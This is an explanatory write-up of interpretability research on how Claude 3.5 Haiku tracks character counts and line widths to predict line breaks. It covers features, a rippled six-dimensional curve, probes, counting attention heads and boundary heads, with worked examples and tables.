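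In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important pairs included features for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed those features from the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. In the line-breaking graph, the strongest key-side feature was active when the previous line was 40 to 60 characters long, and the strongest query-side feature was active when the current character count was 35 to 50. This pairing suggested that the head compares the current count with the line width.

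The method explains a head's scores, but attention also depends on how each token's score compares with the others. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that kept a head from attending elsewhere. With rotary encoding, the score also depends on distance, which doesn't appear in the features.

### The circuit in outline

The explanation that Gurnee and colleagues arrived at has four stages:

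1. Attention heads in the first two layers combine the lengths of the tokens since the last newline into a character count.
2. At each newline, a partly different set of heads measures the line that has just ended, which gives the model its evidence about the line width.
3. Boundary heads compare the count with the width. By about a third of the way through the model, there are features for how many characters remain.
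4. Late in the model, other features combine the characters remaining with the length of the likely next word, and raise or lower the probability of a newline.

The rest of the circuit depends on the character count, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in four ways: as a set of features, a subspace, a curve in that subspace, and a set of probes.

### Ten features with overlapping ranges

To find all the features that represent the character count, the researchers grouped the tokens of the synthetic texts by count and averaged each feature's activation within each group. Ten features rose and fell smoothly and varied strongly with the count. Each is active over a range of positions, and the ranges overlap. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strength indicates where in the overlap the token lies. The ranges widen along the line, from a few characters at the start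 to many more at later positions.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons in mammal brains that are each active when the animal is in a particular place. On a narrow track, different cells are active along different stretches, much as different features are active along a line of text. The features' ranges widen at higher character counts, similar to how brains represent larger numbers less precisely. Curve detectors in image models are also similar, since each responds to a range of orientations. In all of these cases, overlapping detectors cover a continuous quantity. The researchers call the biological analogies suggestive and imperfect, and the resemblance alone doesn't show that brains and language models compute these quantities in the same way.

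### A curve in six dimensions

If one feature weakens smoothly as the next strengthens, the activations should move along a curve from the first feature's direction to the second's as the count rises. To look for this curve directly, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream after layer 2 (the third layer, since they number from 0) over all tokens with the same character count. Averaging over many tokens mostly removes what the words mean and leaves what the tokens share, which is their position in the line.

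Averaging gave 150 vectors, one for each character count from 1 to 150. In a principal component analysis, six directions account for 95 percent of the variation among them. This figure applies only to the averages, because the count is a small part of what any single token's residual stream vector contains.

Within the six dimensions, the averages lie in order along a curve that resembles a helix in the first three directions and has a more complicated twist in the next three. The researchers call it a manifold, the mathematical term for a shape that looks flat (here, nearly straight) at close range. To read a count from a token, one can project its vector into the subspace and find the nearest point on the curve. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the length of the projection as the model's confidence in the estimate.

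They then rebuilt the curve using only the ten features. The result stays close to the original, with slight kinks near the direction of each feature. Ten features can reproduce 150 average vectors reasonably well because two or three are active at a time, and their proportions represent the counts in between. Later experiments that change the activations inside the subspace confirm that it also affects what the model predicts.

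### Probes for 150 separate counts

The fourth description comes from probes that treat each count as its own category. A logistic probe learns one weight vector for every count from 1 to 150, takes the dot product of each vector with the residual stream, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities with a softmax. Unlike a linear regression, it doesn't require the count to increase along a single direction. Multiplying the weight vectors by an attention head's weight matrices also shows how the head transforms each count.

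The probes trained after layer 1 have a root mean squared error of 5 characters, which is large for a task in which one character can decide whether a word fits. At the end of the aluminum prompt, an error of 5 could reduce the estimate of remaining characters from eight to three, which is too few even for " tin". However, the count after layer 1 is an early estimate. When Gurnee and colleagues trained probes after each of layers 0 to 3, the similarity between neighbouring counts became more sharply peaked at every layer, which makes the counts easier to tell apart. The widening ranges of the features also suggest that the error is smaller at the start of a line than near the end of a long one.

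The weight vectors occupy nearly the same kind of small space as the averages, with six directions accounting for 82 percent of their variation.

### Why a linear probe can't detect the curve

A linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. A fit this good only requires the count to increase fairly steadily along some direction, whatever the vectors do in all other directions. It therefore doesn't show that the model stores the count as a length along one direction.

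The probe's $R^2$ of 0.985 does not show that the counts lie along a straight line, because a semicircle can produce the same score as a slightly noisy straight line. If 150 counts are spaced equally from one end of a semicircle to the other, the best linear regression on their coordinates uses only each point's position along the diameter, and its $R^2$ is also 0.985. The exact match is a coincidence, since the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a semicircle and noise also affects the probe's predictions.

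The probe works on the semicircle, but its precision is uneven. Neighbouring counts are clearly separated along the diameter near the middle, but they have nearly the same value near the ends, where the semicircle runs almost at right angles to the diameter.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with historical years. In their data, the vectors for years rise and fall in waves along each principal component, but a linear probe can still recover the year by adding the waves together. Each faster wave that the probe can use improves its precision.

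In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average vectors for the different character counts lie along a curve. It takes six directions to account for 95 percent of their variation, whereas one direction would account for nearly all of it if they lay along a straight line.

### Ringing

The vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions. As the counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors becomes negative and then positive again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the ripples that appear next to a sharp peak in signal processing. It occurs in the average vectors, the probe weights and the feature directions.

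A simplified model explains ringing. It starts with 150 unit vectors arranged in a circle, each similar to its near neighbours and at right angles to all the others. This is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions. The problem is then to find the vectors in five dimensions whose similarities come closest to this ideal.

Because the ideal similarity depends only on distance around the circle, one can write it as a sum of waves that complete a whole number of cycles on the way round. This is a Fourier decomposition. A constant takes one dimension, and every wave takes two, one for its cosine and one for its sine. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the largest components, which are the constant, the wave with one cycle and the wave with two. If the ideal peak is only a few counts wide, these components have almost the same size. Treating them as equal gives the similarity between two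 counts that are $\Delta$ apart:

$$s(\Delta) = \frac{1}{5}\left(1 + 2\cos\frac{2\pi\Delta}{150} + 2\cos\frac{4\pi\Delta}{150}\right)$$

The table compares this with an ideal in which the similarity has disappeared at a distance of five.

| Distance between counts | Ideal similarity | Similarity in five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.00 |
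| 45 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 75 | 0 | 0.20 |

A narrow peak requires many fast waves. Without them, the peak is much broader, and the remaining waves no longer cancel out away from it, so their sum dips below zero and rises again. In three dimensions, the same vectors trace a rippled circle.

Gurnee and colleagues describe rippled representations as optimal, which is true in the sense that no other set of five-dimensional vectors comes closer, measured by squared error, to the similarities they chose. The result doesn't show that training pushes a model towards those similarities.

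The construction's Fourier waves account for at most 10 percent less of the real curve's variance than the same number of principal components, which capture as much variance as possible. One reason for the gap is that the waves are evenly spaced, while the model represents high counts less finely than low ones. The construction also correctly predicts that ringing grows as the peak narrows. From layer 0 to layer 3, the similarity peaks become narrower and the secondary peaks become higher.

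Ringing can occur without Fourier waves. In a simulation, the researchers confined 100 points to the surface of a six-dimensional sphere. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with two rings of similarity. In three dimensions, they formed a curve like the seam of a baseball, a shape that other researchers have found in representations of colours and dates.

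However, a single matrix can shift every point along the Fourier curve by the same number of characters, which isn't possible for most of the simulated curves. This works because adding one to every count rotates each cosine and sine pair by a fixed angle. Rotary encoding uses the same principle for token positions. An attention head can use such a matrix to match each count with a slightly larger one, which is how the boundary heads detect that a line is nearly full.

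Karkada and colleagues offer another reason why models might learn waves. They assume that how often two words occur near each other depends only on the distance between the things they name, such as the number of weeks between two months. They prove that word vectors learned from such statistics vary as Fourier waves, and that the faster waves produce ripples. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry. Both theories concern words and concepts that appear in the text. A wrapped paragraph contains no word for the character count, which the model has to compute, so neither theory directly explains the curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

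### Why a curve works better than a line

The vectors for neighbouring counts must be some minimum distance apart for the model to distinguish them despite noise. If the counts are spaced at this distance along a straight line from the origin, the vector for a count of 150 is 150 times as long as the vector for a count of 1. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a large range of lengths is a problem for a transformer. Shrinking the line would put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish.

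Placing the counts along a curve keeps them apart without making any vector very long. On a circle, 150 counts with neighboring counts 1 unit apart need vectors only 24 units long. Adding waves of the same size with two and three cycles, for six dimensions in total, reduces the length to 11, because the faster waves make the curve longer without taking it further from the origin. Character counts don't form a closed loop, so the model needs somewhat longer vectors than this, but they can still be much shorter than on a line.

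Transformers also rescale the residual stream between computations, which removes most differences in vector length. After rescaling, the model can distinguish two counts only by the directions of their vectors. All the directions to points on one straight line fit within 180 degrees, which leaves an average of at most 1.2 degrees between neighbouring counts. A curve that winds through several dimensions can leave larger angles between them.

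At the other extreme, the model could give every count its own dimension, but this would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also be sensitive to noise. A count of 42 would be no more similar to 43 than to 140, so a small error in the estimate would produce a completely different vector. The rippled curve uses few dimensions and still keeps close counts similar. Building it takes several attention heads, because the output of a single head can't bend much more than its input.

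### Features or geometry

Describing the count with ten features is useful only if those features reflect the model rather than the choice of dictionary. Because a continuous curve has no natural pieces, a larger dictionary could in principle keep dividing it into smaller ranges. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features with very similar ranges in each, including the widening along the line. They suggest that the start of the line gives the features a fixed point from which to develop. The comparison shows that the division doesn't depend much on dictionary size, although a different method of finding features might divide the curve differently.

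Some character count features cover the same range of counts but respond differently to the line width. For example, three features are active from about 20 to 45 characters into a line. One is active at every width, another is more active on wide lines, and the third is more active on lines that are nearly full. Researchers call this feature splitting. These features carry information about the width as well as the count.

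Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, and argue that the geometric one is simpler. A boundary head compares character counts with line widths. If each had ten features, a feature-by-feature account of the head would have to list 100 interactions. The geometric account is that the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset. The researchers call the extra detail in the feature description a "complexity tax". A description of a computation can be true but needlessly complicated if it misses a structure that the pieces share.

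The geometric description also has drawbacks. It took the researchers a lot of time, and it was possible because anyone can calculate the true character count at each token and sort the activations by it. Most of what a language model represents, such as the tone of a sentence or the plausibility of a claim, has no such scale. Even for the character count, the researchers first needed the features to learn which quantities to measure. They describe their result as an existence proof and call for methods that would find such curves automatically.

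## Attention heads that count the characters since the last newline

Claude 3.5 Haiku builds its early estimate of the character count in layers 0 and 1, mostly with attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads' outputs affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs' outputs, so they left the MLPs out of their analysis. Even without the MLPs, they call counting the most complicated mechanism they studied.

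A counting head has to combine the number of tokens since the last newline with the lengths of those tokens. The token count comes from the head's attention pattern, and the lengths come from the embeddings.

### Token lengths in the embeddings

To see how Haiku's embeddings represent token length, the researchers averaged the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, from 1 to 14, and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. The first three directions account for 70 percent of the variation. Along the first two, the averages form a rough circle in order of length, and along the third they rise and fall. The shape is a small version of the rippled curve for the character count.

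Layer 0 also has features for short, medium and long words, with overlapping ranges. Some common tokens activate none of them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that features specific to those tokens encode length along with the tokens' other properties.

The model has to learn the lengths of tokens in training, and it learns part of this through other properties of words. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) points out that short words tend to be frequent function words such as "of", while long words tend to be rarer content words. An embedding that reflects a word's frequency and type therefore also contains some information about its length.

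Large models seem to learn much more than this correlation. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained small networks to predict a token's length from its embedding in various models. For LLaMA2-7B, the mean squared error was 0.35, a typical error of 0.6 characters. For Word2Vec, an older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words, the mean squared error was 9.48, or about three characters. The models differ in vocabulary and training text as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap.

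These networks were nonlinear, but an attention head's OV circuit can only apply a matrix, so a head may be unable to extract some of the information that Hiraoka and Okazaki found. In Haiku, however, the weights of the counting heads show that a matrix is enough to separate short tokens from long ones.

### A toy model with one head

Gurnee and colleagues first describe how a single head could count characters in principle. The construction has three parts:

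1. The head uses the last newline as its attention sink. Right after the newline, all its attention is there.
2. Every later token takes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the attention, so after $j$ tokens the newline has $1 - \alpha j$ left.
3. The OV circuit writes nothing for the newline. For any other token, it writes a vector in a fixed direction $u$, with a length proportional to the number of characters in the token.

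If the $k$-th token has $c_k$ characters, the head's output after $j$ tokens is

$$h_j = (1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \sum_{k=1}^{j} \alpha\, c_k\, u = \alpha\,(c_1 + \dots + c_j)\,u$$

The sum in brackets is the character count. With $\alpha = 0.05$, after "fathers brought forth" the head puts 85 percent of its attention on the newline and outputs $0.05 \times 21u = 1.05u$. At the end of that line, which has seven tokens and 40 characters, it puts 65 percent on the newline and outputs $2u$. The opening line of the Gettysburg Address also has seven tokens, but its 34 characters would give $1.7u$, so even this simple head distinguishes two lines with the same number of tokens.

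The newline's share of attention falls to zero after $1/\alpha$ tokens, or 20 in this example. At 4.5 characters per token, that is a line of about 90 characters, but Haiku handles lines of 150. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could cover longer lines with several heads that start counting at different points. They also mention a variant in which longer tokens get proportionally more attention.

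Giving each token a fixed share of attention is difficult because the softmax divides the attention again whenever a token arrives. If the newline's score always exceeds the others by 3, a single token after the newline gets 4.7 percent of the attention, but each of seven tokens gets only 3.7 percent, and each of twenty only 2.5 percent. The output then grows too slowly on long lines. To keep the share constant, the newline's score must fall as the newline gets further away. This dilution is a problem here, but the argument that a head can recover position from an anchor's $1/n$ share of attention relies on it.

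The larger problem is that the counts all lie on a straight ray from the origin, because every token's contribution points along $u$ and so does every possible sum. As the previous section explained, a straight ray is a poor way to keep 150 counts apart.

### What the heads in layer 0 do

The real counting heads also use the last newline as a sink, but their attention doesn't leave it at a steady rate. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the newline. After that it spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens, and the newline's share falls to zero. Each head has its own values of $s$, the number of tokens during which the newline receives all the attention, and $r$, the largest number of tokens in the window.

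In layer 0, each query and key is computed from the embedding of a single token. The residual stream doesn't yet contain a count the head could use, so any effect of the distance to the newline on its attention must come from the position encoding. Gurnee and colleagues measured the resulting attention patterns but didn't trace them to particular frequencies in that encoding.

The amount of attention on the newline is already a rough measure of how far into the line the current token is. The OV circuit converts it into characters, using an average token length of about 4:

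| Attention | Position in the line | Estimated character count |
|---|---|---|
| All on the newline | about $s$ tokens or fewer | $4s$ |
| Partly on the newline | in between | a mixture, weighted by attention |
| None on the newline | at least $s + r$ tokens | $4(s + r)$, corrected for token length |

A head represents an estimate of 16 characters by adding a vector to the residual stream. The vector raises the scores of the probes for counts near 16 and lowers the scores of the other probes.

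Gurnee and colleagues explain one head, L0H1 (head 1 of layer 0), in detail. It attends to the newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and then to roughly the previous four to eight tokens. With $s = 4$ and $r = 8$, the formula gives 4 × 4 = 16 characters when all the attention is on the newline and 12 × 4 = 48 when none of it is.

L0H1's weights match the first figure well. When the head attends to the newline, it raises the probes for counts of 5 to 20 and lowers those for 30 to 80. This is a reasonable estimate because three tokens average about 15 characters and rarely reach 30.

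The second figure is less exact. In their walkthrough, the researchers put the head's default estimate at about 40 characters, based on eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. The formula gives 48 because it uses the widest window and a token length of 4. The window has no sharp edge, so both numbers only approximate the head's output.

### The correction for long and short tokens

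Once the head attends to words, it can also take their lengths into account. To find out how, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the average embedding for each token length by the head's OV matrix and compared the result with the probes for the character count. This calculation uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on a particular prompt. If the tokens in L0H1's window are shorter than about four characters, the head raises the probes for 10 to 35 characters and lowers those above 40. If they have five characters or more, it does the opposite.

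An idealised version of the correction shows how much it could help. Suppose that the newline has no attention left and that the head adds, for each of the $r$ tokens in its window, the difference between the token's length and 4:

$$4(s+r) + \sum_{k \in \text{window}} (c_k - 4) = 4s + \sum_{k \in \text{window}} c_k$$

The right-hand side is the true length of the tokens in the window plus a guess of four characters for each of the $s$ tokens before the window. The results below are for two invented twelve-word lines, with each word treated as one token. The long-word line is "Several European governments quietly abandoned nuclear research programmes following widespread political opposition". The short-word line is "It is up to us to do it if he or she".

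| | Long words | Short words |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate without correction | 48 | 48 |
| Characters in the last eight tokens | 80 | 25 |
| Estimate with correction | 96 | 41 |
| True character count | 116 | 36 |

Without the correction, the head would give the same estimate for both lines, although one is more than three times as long as the other. The remaining errors come from the first four words, which the head counts as 16 characters in both lines. They actually take up 36 characters in the first line and 11 in the second.

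The real head is less precise than this. For the long words, L0H1 raises the probes for all counts above about 40 characters, which signals to later layers that the line is long but doesn't distinguish 70 characters from 116.

When the newline has only part of the attention, the head mixes its two estimates in proportion to the attention. For example, if a newline precedes each of the first two Gettysburg lines and still has five eighths of the attention at the end of the line, with the seven tokens sharing the rest equally, L0H1 would estimate 28 characters for both lines without a correction. With the idealised correction, it would estimate about 31 for the first and 33 for the second, where the true counts are 34 and 40. The estimates are in the right order but too close together, because most of the attention is still on the newline, which carries no information about the words.

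Most of the counting heads also give more attention to longer tokens. In a line of long words, this would draw attention away from the newline sooner and raise the estimated character count, which is the right direction.

### Why the count needs several heads

L0H1 is useful only over part of a line. Its output is the same at the second and third tokens, because in both cases it attends only to the newline. By the twelfth token it no longer attends to the newline at all, and from then on its output depends only on the lengths of recent tokens, not on how far the line has gone. The other heads in layer 0 have different values of $s$, so each is sensitive to a different stretch of the line.

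Combining the heads also produces the curve. If we ignore the length correction, each head's output is a mixture of the vector it writes for the newline and the vector it writes for ordinary tokens, so it lies on the straight line between them. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the average output of each layer-0 head and found that each one runs almost along a single line.

Three hypothetical heads show how straight outputs can add up to a curve. They have $s$ values of 4, 12 and 20, all with $r = 8$, and write in directions at right angles to each other. The table gives the share of attention that has moved from the newline to other tokens, assuming a steady rate.

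| Tokens since the newline | Head A ($s=4$) | Head B ($s=12$) | Head C ($s=20$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we read each row as the coordinates of a point, the sum of the outputs moves along one edge of a cube, then turns onto a second edge and then a third. The path is 3 units long, but its end is 1.7 units from its start. Heads whose ranges overlap would round off the corners. A single column can't produce a turn, because any matrix the head applies can rotate or stretch a straight line but can't bend it.

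An MLP could bend it, since MLPs are nonlinear. The argument that the model needs several heads therefore depends on the MLPs contributing little to the count. The fourfold difference between attention and MLPs supports this but doesn't rule out some contribution from the MLPs.

To test how well the heads predict the count together, the researchers summed their outputs, compared the sum with each of the 150 character-count probes, and took the best match as the prediction. Five heads in layer 0 predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. One of the five appears to be a previous-token head, which the researchers left out of their plots of the individual outputs. With eleven heads from the first two layers, the $R^2$ rose to 0.97, which makes the typical error about a third smaller.

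These figures show that a small number of heads write a good estimate of the count, but not how much worse the model would do without any one of them. The causal tests on the character count don't measure this either, because they change the whole subspace rather than switching off individual counting heads.

### How layer 1 refines the estimate

The heads in layer 1 work in much the same way, but they have one more source of information. In layer 0, the word " the" has the same embedding wherever it appears in a line. By layer 1, its residual stream also contains a rough character count, so a head that attends to " the" can copy both the word's length and an estimate of its position in the line.

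Gurnee and colleagues checked this by passing the layer-0 probes for the character count through the OV matrices of the layer-1 heads and comparing the results with the layer-1 probes. The matrices do connect the two sets of counts, and they also respond to the lengths of the attended tokens, as in layer 0.

Individual layer-1 heads can't bend their inputs either, but their outputs are already curved because the layer-0 estimates they read lie along a curve. Adding several of these outputs gives the more complicated shape described in the previous section.

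The researchers say the repeated computation "appears" to be what sharpens the estimate, but they don't give a formula for it as they do for layer 0. Averaging plausibly contributes, because if a head attends to several recent tokens, their separate errors partly cancel. The head would also have to add the number of characters between those tokens and the current one, which a matrix can do approximately by moving every point along the curve. Averaging helps less when the estimates share an error, which is likely for tokens a few places apart because their layer-0 windows overlap.

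Other models may count characters in later layers. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found the count easiest to read between layers 3 and 18 in seven open models, and never in the first two layers.

### Measuring the line width at a newline

Haiku infers the line width from the length of each finished line, which it represents at the newline. Features for different widths cover overlapping ranges, like those for the character count. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct similarly stores the length of repeated strings at the closing delimiter.

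Haiku seems to measure a finished line with the same kind of distributed counting, but with a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues think this is because the newline sink doesn't work unchanged when the current token is itself a newline. A head that attends to the nearest newline would attend to the current token and measure a length of zero. To measure the line, it has to attend to the previous newline instead. Some of these heads also attend to the marker "@@", which the researchers later used to mislead the model.

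A single finished line can be well short of the width, so the model should combine several. Gurnee and colleagues didn't study how it does this. They mention two possibilities: the model could take the longest line so far, or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. For the Gettysburg passage wrapped at 40 characters, an average that gives the newest line half the weight would develop like this:

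| Line | Characters | Longest so far | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 37 |
| 3 | 39 | 40 | 38 |
| 4 | 37 | 40 | 37.5 |

The longest line gives the correct width from the second line on. The average stays below the width, because no line can exceed it and most fall short, so a model that used an average would have to add a few characters. But the longest line overestimates the width if a document contains one overlong line, such as a web address that can't be broken, or if the width becomes narrower partway through. The maximum would then stay too high for the rest of the text, while an average would recover after a few normal lines.

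## Attention heads that detect the end of the line

After the first few layers, the residual stream at each token contains a character count, and the residual stream at the last newline contains a measure of the line width. These are at different positions in the text, so the model can't yet subtract one from the other. Boundary heads combine them by attending to the newline when the current line is nearly full, so the amount of attention on the newline reflects how much room remains.

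### Matching the count with the width

A head's query comes from the current token, so it can carry the character count. The key at the newline can carry the line width. If the query and key match best when the count is slightly below the width, the head will attend to other tokens early in the line and to the newline near the end.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku works this way, starting with one that the attribution graph had linked to features for an approaching line end. They trained 150 probes for line width, like those for character count. They then multiplied the count probes by the head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix, and compared every count with every width.

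| Where they compared the probes | Best match | Highest cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Count equal to width | About 0.25 |
| After the boundary head's query and key weights | Count slightly below width | About 1 |
| After the weights of a random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | Not reported |

In the residual stream, the vectors for a character count of 42 and a line width of 42 are only slightly similar. The model keeps counts and widths mostly separate there, so a component that reads one gets little interference from the other. The boundary head removes this separation by mapping the counts with its query matrix, and the widths with its key matrix, into the same small space. The counts and widths each form a curve in this space, and the two curves line up almost perfectly, with one rotated relative to the other so that each count lies next to a slightly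 larger width. Gurnee and colleagues call this rotation a twist.

A head's query and key space has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream, so projecting two curves into it could make them look alike by accident. The random head is a control for this, and its lack of structure suggests that it didn't happen here, although one head is a small sample.

Even when the cosine similarity is near 1, the attention the newline gets also depends on the lengths of the vectors, everything else in the residual stream, and the scores of the other tokens in the softmax. The researchers therefore also measured the heads' attention on real tokens and found that it rises and falls with the remaining space, as expected from the weights.

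The same rotation works at every line width because it shifts all the counts together. It also works for other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars in a table. The QK circuit does the comparison, and the OV circuit can separately copy the type of separator the head found.

### Why one number each is not enough

Suppose the model stored the count $i$ and the width $k$ each as a length along a single direction. The head could rescale each number, but its score would be a multiple of their product, so it would react sooner on wider lines, when it should react later. For example, a count of 42 and a width of 50 have a product of 2,100. If the head switches to the newline at that product, it works correctly on 50-character lines, but on 100-character lines it switches at a count of 21, when 79 characters remain.

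Adding a constant to each number, or reversing its sign, changes these thresholds, but no choice of constants puts the threshold eight characters before the margin at every width. For any one width, the score also changes linearly with the count, so it can't peak near the margin and fall on both sides.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the comparison needs a representation with more than one dimension. This is right if the head has only the two numbers to multiply, but a head that can also read a constant has another option. Its query could be $(i, 1)$ and its key $(1, -k)$, which gives

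$$q \cdot k = i - k$$

This score is −8 both at a count of 42 on a 50-character line and at a count of 92 on a 100-character line. A head could therefore apply the same threshold to it at any line width, even though the count and the width each take up only one direction. But the head couldn't attend most strongly at a chosen distance from the margin, as Haiku's boundary heads do. Storing the count as a vector's length also has the problems of range and precision that the curve avoids.

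In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, uses one direction for each number when it finds the larger of two two-digit numbers. The numbers lie along a curve in its activations, as the character counts do in Haiku. But patching the activations along a single direction was enough to change which number the model chose.

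In Qwen, an attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, whatever its value. The residual stream then contains the sum of two nearly perpendicular vectors, one for each number. Neurons in the next MLP compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in the MLP after that combine the results into one answer. Hindupur and colleagues identified 12 such neurons. When they held these neurons at their original values, patching the numbers had much less effect on the answer.

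They show that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, but don't claim that the model would fail without them. The result also limits how far the argument from line-breaking applies. An MLP can compare two numbers without a curve by applying a threshold to their weighted sum. A boundary head compares them inside the attention score, before any MLP has both numbers at the same position.

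### A worked example with circles

The following example illustrates the twist with invented vectors that are simpler than Haiku's. It places character counts and line widths on a circle with a period of 200, so each character takes up 1.8 degrees. The period is longer than the longest line, so a count of 150 does not land near a count of 0.

A width of 50 is at 90 degrees and a count of 42 is at 75.6 degrees. Without a rotation, this width would best match a count of 50. To respond most strongly when eight characters remain, the head rotates every count forward by 8 × 1.8 = 14.4 degrees, which brings the count of 42 to 90 degrees, the same angle as the width. On a 120-character line, the same rotation moves a count of 112 from 201.6 to 216 degrees, the angle of the width of 120.

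One circle gives a broad peak. To narrow it, we can add waves that go round two and three times in the same period. Three waves fill six dimensions, two for each. Write $r = k - i$ for the characters remaining and $r_0$ for the head's preferred value. With three waves of equal size, the score is

$$s(r) = \cos\frac{2\pi(r-r_0)}{200} + \cos\frac{4\pi(r-r_0)}{200} + \cos\frac{6\pi(r-r_0)}{200}$$

This has the same form as the score of a rotary head that attends a fixed number of tokens back, except that the distance is in characters and the model has to compute both positions itself.

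The table shows the scores on a 50-character line for a head tuned to eight characters remaining, as percentages of the highest score.

| Characters remaining | Character count | One wave | Three waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 25% | −44% |
| 40 | 10 | 54% | −29% |
| 30 | 20 | 77% | 16% |
| 20 | 30 | 93% | 69% |
| 8 | 42 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 50 | 97% | 86% |

When 30 characters remain, the line still has room for several words, but the score with one wave is 77 percent of its peak. Using three waves lowers it to 16 percent.

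The softmax makes the difference much larger. Suppose the peak score is 10 and the other tokens together have as much weight as a single token with a score of 7. When eight characters remain, the newline gets 95 percent of the attention in both versions. When 30 remain, it gets 67 percent with one wave and 0.4 percent with three.

The softmax also limits the effect of ringing, which carries over from the count vectors to the scores. If the real peak had a score of 10, a false peak a fifth as high would have a score of 2 and get about 0.03 percent as much attention weight.

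### Sliding a curve along itself

The example works because a matrix can move every count forward by the same number of characters. For the slowest wave, the matrix is a rotation by $\alpha = 14.4$ degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

The rotation angle doesn't depend on the count, so the same matrix maps 42 to 50 and 112 to 120. The second wave needs a rotation of 28.8 degrees and the third needs 43.2. The three rotations form one six-by-six matrix, which the head's query and key weights can implement.

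A matrix can't slide most curves along themselves. Because a matrix is linear, in two dimensions its effect on two vectors that aren't multiples of each other determines its effect on all others. Suppose the first three points on a curve are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A matrix that moves each point to the next must be a quarter turn, so the fourth point has to be (0, −1). If the fourth point is anywhere else, no matrix can move each point to the next.

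In six dimensions, the first seven points usually determine all the rest in the same way, so in a curve of 150 counts they fix the other 143. If the vectors also stay about the same length along a long curve, the curve must be a sum of circular motions at fixed speeds, as in the Fourier construction.

The baseball seam from the earlier simulation fails this test, even though its points are well spread out. In three dimensions, a rotation moves every point in a circle around an axis. The seam isn't a circle, so no rotation can slide it smoothly along itself.

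Gurnee and colleagues prove the general result for the Fourier curve by starting with one dimension for each count. In that space, adding one to the count only relabels the coordinates. This leaves the ideal similarities unchanged, because they depend only on the distance between counts. The relabelling therefore also preserves the subspace that best approximates them in a few dimensions, provided that the subspace includes both the cosine and the sine of each wave it uses. Within that subspace, the relabelling is a rotation that takes each count to the next.

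Because Haiku's real curve is less finely spaced at high counts, a single matrix may shift some counts by a few more characters than others. The researchers report only an average offset for each head, which doesn't show how much the offset varies with line width. But the count and width curves align almost perfectly after the head applies its weights, which shows that the shift works well enough along most of their length.

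### Why the model uses several boundary heads

A head with a peaked response has an ambiguous output because the response takes the same value twice, once on each side of the peak. In Haiku, the head labeled boundary head 0 can't distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17. Many words that fit in 17 characters don't fit in 5, so a model with only this head would often break lines in the wrong place.

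Boundary heads with different offsets solve this problem. In the circle example, a head tuned to 11 characters remaining gives 92 percent of its peak score at both 5 and 17. A second head tuned to 5 gives 100 percent at 5 and 69 percent at 17, so the two heads' scores together distinguish the cases.

To study how Haiku's attention heads together detect the end of the line, Gurnee and colleagues trained a third set of probes, one for each count of remaining characters below 40. For three boundary heads in the same layer, they measured the share of attention on the newline and the size of each head's output in the space of these probes. The heads responded most strongly at different distances from the end of the line, and the ranges of distances they responded to overlapped.

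What matters for precision is where a head's output changes, since a flat response can't separate neighbouring values. The researchers found these ranges of strong variation:

| Characters remaining | Head 0 | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Varies | | |
| 5 to 10 | Varies | | Varies |
| 10 to 15 | | Varies | Varies |
| 15 to 20 | Varies | Varies | |

Head 0's response changes little between 10 and 15, which would fit a peak there. Heads 1 and 2 both change over that range, so together the three heads cover the last 20 characters without a gap.

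The heads' outputs have to stay distinguishable after the residual stream adds them up. If all three heads wrote in the same direction, later layers would receive only the total, and different combinations of outputs could give the same total. In Haiku, each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the lines point in different directions. Their sum is a curve in two dimensions, and the values for different numbers of characters remain evenly spaced along it.

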